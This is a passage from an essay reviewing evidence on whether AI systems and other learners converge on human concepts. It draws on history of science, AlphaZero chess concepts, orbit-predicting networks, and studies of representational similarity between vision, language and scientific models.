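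Astronomers chose this boundary by vote, but it falls at a large gap in nature. In 2006 the astronomer Steven Soter calculated the ratio of each body's mass to the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The ratio is about 1.7 million for the Earth and 5,100 for Mars, the lowest of the eight planets, but only about 0.33 for the asteroid Ceres and 0.08 for Pluto. No known body fell between Mars and Ceres, whose ratios differ by a factor of about 15,000. Under the new concept, we can predict that a planet will have no other body of comparable size in its zone, which didn't follow from merely orbiting the Sun.

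Many planetary geologists would prefer to define planets by roundness alone, because bodies massive enough to become round often have layered interiors and active surfaces. Their definition would include Pluto and large moons. The vote settled which group the word "planet" refers to, but a learner could discover either group and would have reason to use both.

### What survived

Many folk categories of plants and animals match scientific species closely. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. Brent Berlin and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the basic plant categories of Tzeltal speakers in Mexico each corresponded to a single botanical species, and most of the others covered several. Broader folk categories match scientific groups less well. The Kalam of New Guinea don't count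 the cassowary as a bird, and "tree" covers plants from many separate lineages. Species of bacteria had no folk names at all, and the best matches come from conspicuous organisms in a single area, where few closely related species live side by side.

Individuals, too, keep older concepts after they have learned the scientific ones. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 university students with extensive training in science and mathematics to judge 200 statements as quickly as possible. Some statements were true on both the naive and the scientific view, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others were true only on the scientific view, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". In all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics, the students were slower and less accurate when the two views conflicted. In 2009 Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found that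 even biology professors took longer to classify plants than animals as living things.

The delay suggests that the students had to suppress an answer from the older view, though less practice with the scientific view could explain some of it. Carey (2000) writes in *Science Education as Conceptual Change* that the average student doesn't complete these conceptual changes until well into the second decade of life.

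Everyday language also preserves older concepts. Buyse notes in *Heat* that the word still means "hotness" in ordinary English, alongside two scientific meanings. Khalidi describes a 1994 study in which Barbara Malt found that people's beliefs about how much H2O a liquid contains don't neatly predict whether they call it water. They thought tea was almost entirely H2O but didn't call it water, yet they called sewer water "water" even though they thought it contained much less. People learned another concept of water from chemistry but kept the old one, which also depends on where a liquid comes from and what it is for.

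### Whether a new theory keeps the old concepts

The history of science supports two opposite expectations about whether more capable learners would keep our concepts. One is that a learner that understood the world much better than we do would abandon many of them, as scientists abandoned the four humors, phlogiston and the ether. People before these revisions were at least as confident in their concepts as we are in ours.

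Wentworth and Lorell, however, give a reason to expect some scientific concepts to carry over to later theories, as Newtonian gravity reappears within general relativity under the right conditions. Suppose Alice holds an old theory and Bob a new one. If the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem hold, including that Alice and Bob agree about the observations, Bob can calculate any natural latent in Alice's theory. Such a concept carries over even if Bob has no word for it.

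Temperature passes this test. Kinetic theory replaced earlier accounts of heat with one based on the motion of molecules. In a simple gas, the average energy of that motion is (3/2)kT, where k is a constant and T is the temperature, so a physicist who knows the molecular energies can recover the thermometer reading. The guarantee holds only where temperature was already a natural latent. A frying pan on a stove has a hot base and a cool handle, so no single part gives a temperature for the whole pan, and neither theory requires one.

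Caloric is a harder case because the theory behind it was wrong. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and others thought heat was an invisible fluid that could flow between bodies but never be created or destroyed. For liquids mixed in an insulated container, this theory predicted correctly that the heat one loses equals the heat the other gains:

m1c1(T1 − T) = m2c2(T − T2)

An observer could calculate the amount transferred from either liquid alone, as redundancy requires. Modern physics keeps this quantity and calls it transferred energy.

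Scientists eventually dropped the idea that a body contains a total amount of caloric. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, which shouldn't happen if the metal holds a fixed supply. In 1783 Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had tested a proposed method for calculating a body's total heat, and different substances gave very different answers. The flaw may have been in the method, but a hidden quantity is a poor candidate for a natural latent if separate measurements of it don't agree.

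In hindsight, the theorem fits both cases. It is less useful in advance, because its guarantee covers only the observations on which the old and new theories agree, and scientists usually adopt a new theory when it predicts something different. Lavoisier, for example, did not know beforehand which observations his theory would fail on.

The guarantee also covers only Alice's concepts, not Bob's. A modern physicist can explain what the Florentines meant by "heat", but the Florentines had no way to express "specific heat". If machines come to understand the world much better than we do, we will likewise have no way to express some of their concepts.

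### Different from ours or untranslatable into ours

A concept can be very different from ours and still easy to translate. A biologist who never uses the category "fish" can define it as all vertebrates except those descended from the first four-limbed ones. This definition is clumsy but picks out the right animals.

Carey has argued that some scientific language can't be translated. Her example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. Edward, in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*, objects to her defense of this view. No modern word means "phlogiston", but a reader can learn the theory and work out that "dephlogisticated air" usually referred to oxygen. People can therefore understand a concept their language has no word for, though they may have to learn the theory around it first. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness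 Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping*, calls the way people gain such concepts bootstrapping. They first learn how new terms relate to one another, and only gradually connect them to what they already know.

A learner's resources determine whether any concept could be permanently out of its reach. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) argue that human thought can probably already express, in principle, anything that a computer program could. They add that limits such as memory matter greatly in practice, and that combining concepts into new ones can expand what a person can actually think. A concept that takes a million words to define in familiar terms would be useless to us, even if it could be translated in principle. A practical test of whether a machine's concept is within our reach is whether people who study it can then apply it to new cases.

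### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. This is good evidence of convergence without human teaching, though people and AlphaZero had the same board, rules and goal.

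In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Before each move, the program compares possible continuations. The researchers searched its network for patterns of activity that were either stronger or weaker throughout the continuation it preferred than in worse ones. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and collected positions that illustrated it.

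The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose different moves from the final version in positions that illustrated a concept, then improve on unseen positions after training on examples. The first condition, which ensured that the weaker version hadn't already learned the concept, removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers also removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

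Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

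Together they improved from 25 percent to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One chess puzzle shows what such a concept can involve. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking a pawn move that weakened the shelter of Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster knew about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but hadn't thought to combine them here.

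The study is small, and no grandmaster practiced on unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. That error looks too small, though the gain is still suggestive. Eight gains, two losses and three ties that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32.

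The researchers kept only concepts that another learner could pick up from examples, so the grandmasters' success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. They tested for novelty by running both human and AlphaZero games through AlphaZero's own network, so the test may have identified positions people rarely reach rather than ideas they lack. The concepts the grandmasters learned seem different from ours but translatable, at least for the best players in the world.

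In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the quality of play rose after superhuman programs appeared. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the improvement to players breaking away from traditional strategies. But some players may have memorized good moves without understanding the reasons for them.

Such reasons are hard to put into words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scored explanations of chess moves by how well their ideas carried over to new positions. Current language models did surprisingly poorly and often just described what was on the board. Having the models look for properties that appear after one move but not after another nearly tripled their average score. The low scores therefore came partly from how the models looked for explanations, so they are weak evidence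 that the engines' ideas can't be expressed in language.

Skill at a task doesn't guarantee general concepts either. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that one network with a grandmaster-level rating of 2750 dropped closer to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. A network could match many of our predictions in familiar situations without having any concept that would support them in unfamiliar ones.

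### Networks that predict orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also discovers Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

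The researchers next trained the network further on the gravitational force acting on planets. If it already represented orbits in Newton's terms, it should have needed only a few examples, but its predictions of force were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to fit these predictions in five samples of solar systems, and got a different wrong law for each. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), where m1 is one of the two masses, and three of the five left out distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

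The network probably had no general concept of force to translate into a formula. A program that searches for a formula will find one even for inaccurate predictions, and different errors will produce different formulas, so we shouldn't conclude that the network had five alien theories of gravity.

The researchers found something similar in networks trained on records of the board game Othello. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but they tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Grouping boards this way makes sense if the only goal is to predict the next move, but it works poorly for a learner that must also count the pieces.

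*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the outcome for orbits depends on how the network is built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so their network had to learn which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions a network could use and measured how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity.

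| Past positions available | Newton's forces (R²) | Shape of Kepler's ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a short memory, the network represented forces, and with a long one it represented ellipses. These are different concepts, but each translates into the other. If a is half the length of the ellipse, r the planet's distance from the Sun, v its speed and GM the strength of the Sun's gravity, then

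1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

Two recent positions are enough to estimate r and v, and therefore a. Conversely, someone who knows the ellipse and the planet's place on it can calculate the force.

The natural latent conditions may explain why the network with a long memory favored ellipses. An observer can work out the whole orbit from either an early or a late stretch of it, and once she knows the orbit, she can learn nothing more about one stretch from the other. The orbit is therefore a natural latent over the two stretches. The force at a single moment is not a natural latent, because it doesn't determine how the planet will move afterward.

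This result doesn't mean that networks will find Newton's law without human guidance. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need only two, and the networks with longer memories predicted better. Their simulated suns also all had the same gravity, so the force depended only on a planet's position, whereas in the earlier study the masses varied. Finally, finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. A learner would be more likely to represent forces if it had to predict tides and rockets as well as orbits.

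The learners in these cases differed in knowledge, skill or memory but dealt with the same phenomena, such as mixed liquids, chess positions and orbits. More capable learners may well use different concepts from ours and still be able to recover the human concepts that summarize the world well. So far, there is only limited evidence that people could learn the concepts of more capable learners.

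## Artificial learners trained on different senses, languages and goals

An experimenter can vary an artificial learner's sensors, training data and goal separately. Wentworth and Lorell cite the similarity between modern neural networks as a sign that convergence is normal, relying partly on a 2024 comparison of networks trained on images with networks trained on text. Other researchers have since repeated, corrected and disputed that comparison. Networks with different sensors agree about broad kinds of things but much less about details. Most of these networks learned from material that people produced.

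### Counting shared neighbors

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar lists in each, much as the container study compared which objects people put in the same pile. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the fifth number in one network's list has no connection with the fifth number in the other's.

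Suppose we give 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia to a vision network and their captions to a language network. For a photograph of a lighthouse, we find the ten other photographs whose representations in the vision network are closest to its own. We then find the ten other captions that the language network represents most similarly to the lighthouse's caption. If four of these captions belong to the ten photographs, the score for the lighthouse is 4/10 = 0.4. The score for the two networks is the average over all 1,024 items.

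Unrelated networks would share a few neighbors by luck. Each chooses ten of the other 1,023 items, so the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The highest possible score is 1, but even networks with the same kind of input fall well short of it. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found these scores on the Wikipedia data:

| Networks compared | Best score |
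|---|---|
| Unrelated networks (expected by chance) | about 0.01 |
| A vision network and a language network | 0.143 |
| Two language networks | about 0.5 |
| Two vision networks | 0.538 |

The score for images and text is about a quarter of the way from chance to the score for two vision networks.

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. It is roughly the correlation between two tables of these similarities, one for each network. If one network stretched all the large distances but kept their order, each input's nearest neighbors would stay the same, but CKA could fall.

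Neither measure directly tests whether one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. Suppose two networks both record a car's model and the angle of the photograph, but one gives far more weight to the model and the other to the angle. A photograph's nearest neighbors could then be entirely different in the two networks, even though rescaling the two features would turn one representation into the other. A low score therefore shows that two networks organize things differently, but it doesn't show that translation is impossible.

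### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as the shadows that real things cast. The researchers found that the better a language network was at predicting text, the more nearest neighbors it shared with vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

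They suggested three pressures toward convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favor simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world. In it, a learner sees which observations occur close together in time and learns to give observations a and b the similarity

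log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

up to a constant. If each of two events occurs in 1 percent of short time periods, and both occur in 0.5 percent, the ratio is .005 / .0001 = 50. The events occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. If a camera and a microphone each gave every event its own distinct reading, learners using either one would find the same ratio and therefore the same similarity.

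Real sensors lose information. Touch can reveal an object's shape but not its color, and a photograph cannot easily convey a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly applies only to sensors that lose nothing, and they expect agreement between other sensors to be limited to the information they share. Carol fell outside the translation theorem for the same reason, since her sensors missed the shared coin.

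### Corrections for chance

Large networks can score as similar partly because of their size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that longer lists of numbers raise CKA even between unrelated representations. Depth can also raise the score. A network processes its input in layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

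To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recorded the best score each time. If 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded 0.30, for example, they would convert a real score of 0.44 to (0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.20. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a network's language ability and its CKA score fell from .86 to .45, but the correlation between language ability and shared neighbors stayed near .85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to one another, but not on how far apart things are.

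That conclusion may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best score among many layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language network.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports agreement beyond close neighbors, using a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language networks join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly measures the same agreement as the neighbor score. Whether networks converge on the overall arrangement of things remains unsettled.

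Some similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score (CKA) of .864 between untrained language networks with random settings, compared with .612 between trained ones. It attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared design and shared data. But training could also have replaced the initial similarity with a different kind, and we can't tell which happened from two overall scores.

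### Images, text and sound

With only 1,024 items, two networks may choose the same neighbor for a car because the collection contains only one other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. A vision network could then find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language network found a caption about the same model of car. The score based on each item's ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbors, the score hardly changed as the collection grew. The networks agreed about an item's broad neighborhood but not about its closest neighbors.

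Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbors among millions must be much closer than ten among a thousand, so the larger collection is a stricter test and scores should fall somewhat. However, pairs of networks with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. The stricter test therefore showed a difference between images and text that was not visible in the small collection.

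Koepke and colleagues also paired photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into classes, with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail can't explain the whole gap between images and text. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

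The ImageNet figures support the second half of this conclusion less clearly than the large collections do. Agreement between images and text about how items are arranged within a class was 77 to 85 percent as high as agreement between two vision networks. Agreement about how the classes themselves are arranged was about 84 percent as high (.79 compared with .94).

The prediction that better language networks agree more with vision networks has also had mixed results. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language networks and found that newer ones didn't continue the trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend did hold across 21 language networks, including newer ones, when the images had careful descriptions. With those descriptions, scores on a general knowledge test correlated with agreement at .66, compared with .46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions.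 The correlation was still .59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Skill at mathematics wasn't significantly related to agreement, which makes sense if the networks share knowledge of visible things.

Researchers can also raise or lower the agreement between vision and language networks by selecting particular images, according to *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026). Testing only clear examples may overstate how much networks agree, as it may have done with the pigeons that were never shown a shrub.

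For sound, Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern in a collection of 100,000 clips: agreement was stable about general surroundings but low about the closest matches. Better language networks didn't agree more with the audio network, perhaps because the captions were so short. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a more positive result. Researchers trained a small link between an audio network and language networks that had learned only from text, and the linked networks could retrieve the right label for the object in a sound clip. So some knowledge of objects can be translated between sound and text, at least once people have supplied matching examples.

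Color allows a direct comparison between artificial learners and people. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colors from how color words co-occur in text and another from how colors co-occur in photographs. Both roughly matched human color perception. People born blind also arrange colors much as sighted people do on average, so language can evidently convey this structure to people as well as to artificial learners. The photographs partly reflect human biology, because ordinary cameras record three bands of light chosen to suit human eyes.

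### Molecules and galaxies

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 networks that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters, while others receive the positions of its atoms in space. On small molecules, these two kinds of network agreed more than vision and language networks had in earlier work. For proteins, networks that read the amino acid sequence and networks that receive the folded structure agreed nearly twice as closely as the best string-and-position pairs did on small molecules.

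We would expect this if shared information limits agreement. For the small molecules in the test, the string already contains most of the information that the atoms' positions would provide, while a Wikipedia caption leaves out far more of what is in its photograph.

As the networks got better at predicting the energy of a material, their representations also became more like those of the best network. But learners can also agree because they miss the same distinctions. When given unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the networks trained on materials produced similar representations that contained little information.

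Telescopes can record the same galaxies in different ways, without captions. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of networks on visible-light images from the ground, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which show how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. The study measured how well a simple formula could use each network's representations of the images to estimate a galaxy's redshift (a guide to its distance), the mass of its stars, and how fast it forms new stars relative to its mass. Networks that did better on these estimates also shared more neighbors, even between images and spectra, but CKA, another measure of similarity between representations, showed no such pattern.

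The remaining differences followed what each telescope can detect. As networks got better, their estimates of mass and redshift improved more with infrared images, and their estimates of star formation improved more with visible-light images. This is good evidence that the networks represented something about the galaxies, not only the images. However, astronomers chose the three quantities, so the test couldn't reveal a useful way of grouping galaxies that they had missed.

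### Training texts in different languages

Huh and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Luca Moschella and colleagues combined parts of networks trained on different languages. They took an encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, from a network trained on one language, such as English, and a decoder, the part that uses those numbers, from a network trained on another, such as French. The two parts worked together even though nobody had trained them to.

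The method describes each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts. Suppose an English review has similarities of .9, .2 and .4 to three English reference reviews. If its French translation has nearly the same similarities to the French versions of those reviews, both networks can use the same three numbers. The experiment suggests that the networks had learned similar relations between texts, although the method still requires knowing which reference texts correspond.

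A successful combination doesn't show which meanings agree. The word embeddings that Thompson and colleagues compared are better evidence, since they matched best for numbers, times and relatives and worst for household items. Speakers of different languages also disagree about the names of household containers, so part of this pattern probably comes from the people who wrote the text.

### Training for different objectives

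Networks trained on the same kind of picture can have different objectives, such as naming the object in a picture, filling in hidden parts, or recognizing that two altered copies come from the same picture. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with various objectives, designs and training sets. Networks that did well on many visual tasks represented photographs of places in similar ways, while weaker networks differed more. This fits the earlier argument that learners with many goals should converge more than specialists. Huh and colleagues also doubt that systems built for narrow purposes would converge.

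Changing one network's objective gives a more controlled comparison. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, shared more neighbors with language networks than other vision networks did. Additional training to classify pictures reduced this overlap, but the overall score doesn't show which kinds of content changed.

Shi and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified model. Two learners with different objectives of a certain kind, which reward telling related pairs of observations from unrelated ones, will agree on the order of distances if they see enough data, but not on the distances themselves. For example, one learner might record three degrees of association as 1, 10 and 100 and the other as 0, 1 and 2, but each can translate the other's numbers because the order is the same. Several of the theory's predictions failed for trained networks outside the model, so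 we can't conclude from the proof that ordinary networks will agree even on order.

Training an agent to act for a reward is a bigger change than giving a network a new way to process the same pictures, because the agent's goal affects where it goes and therefore what it observes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) sets out to test convergence among networks that predict the consequences of actions, an extension it describes as largely unexplored. The chess program AlphaZero learned from a reward, but it had the same goal as human players.

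### Training data as a common ancestor

Nearly all the image and text networks learned from things that people chose to photograph, describe or label. This is Galton's problem in another form. Comparing 55 language networks with one vision network doesn't provide 55 independent cases if the language networks were trained on much the same text.

Shared data can produce agreement even without shared labels. People put candles on birthday cakes, photograph the cakes and write about them. A vision network may therefore represent cakes and candles as related, and so may a language network that has never received an image. Their agreement would partly reflect this human custom. Koepke and colleagues regard the broad agreement between images and text as the expected result of overlapping internet data.

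Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the scientific networks in a family tree according to the similarity of their representations. The networks grouped mainly by training data, and only then by features of their design. One network trained on small molecules was far from a network with a very similar design trained on materials. Many of these networks also learned to predict forces and energies from simulations, so what they learned also reflects the physicists' theories behind those simulations.

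Labels and captions raise a more serious problem than photographs do. Photographers influence which cats a network sees, but they don't make cats look alike, and a network trained without labels has to find that resemblance itself. Labels give the network people's own groupings. Language models learn from even more of these human judgments, so if a model's answer to whether a bookend is furniture matches people's, that is partly because it learned from them.

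Networks could also converge because their designers make similar choices, even if other kinds of mind are possible. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that think like people and prefer designs that run well on existing hardware.

### A test without human text or labels

A better test would place several groups of learners in the same environment and give them no human text, labels or photographs. One group might have cameras, another sonar and a third touch sensors. Within each group, some learners would have to find food, some avoid collisions and some build shelters. Because the experimenters would know where each learner was at any time, they could match the learners' observations of the same object without captions.

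The experimenters would also need several network designs, so that a shared design couldn't explain the results. They could use untrained networks to measure how much similarity exists before learning, and repeated training with the same sensor and task to estimate how much agreement is realistic. After training, they could check whether the learners chose the same close neighbors among millions of observations, and whether one learner could apply another's category to new objects, including ambiguous ones. The learners' sensors would also need to overlap in what they can detect, because otherwise the learners might fail to converge simply because they had received different information.

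The galaxy study comes closest to this among the comparisons of sensors. Two of its networks learned only from astronomical data, one from images and the other from spectra, without human-written descriptions of the galaxies. But the spectrum network's developers designed it for a system that matches spectra with images of the same galaxies, so its agreement with image networks may not be fully independent. Neither network acted on its surroundings or pursued a goal in them. The comparison of chicks with networks also used no labels and gave both learners the same surroundings, but both learned by sight.

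The artificial learners in these studies differed in their sensors, training text or objectives, but most shared human-made data and similar designs. Capable learners can agree on broad similarities when their sensors provide overlapping information, but they often disagree on finer ones. It is unclear how much they would agree without a shared human source.
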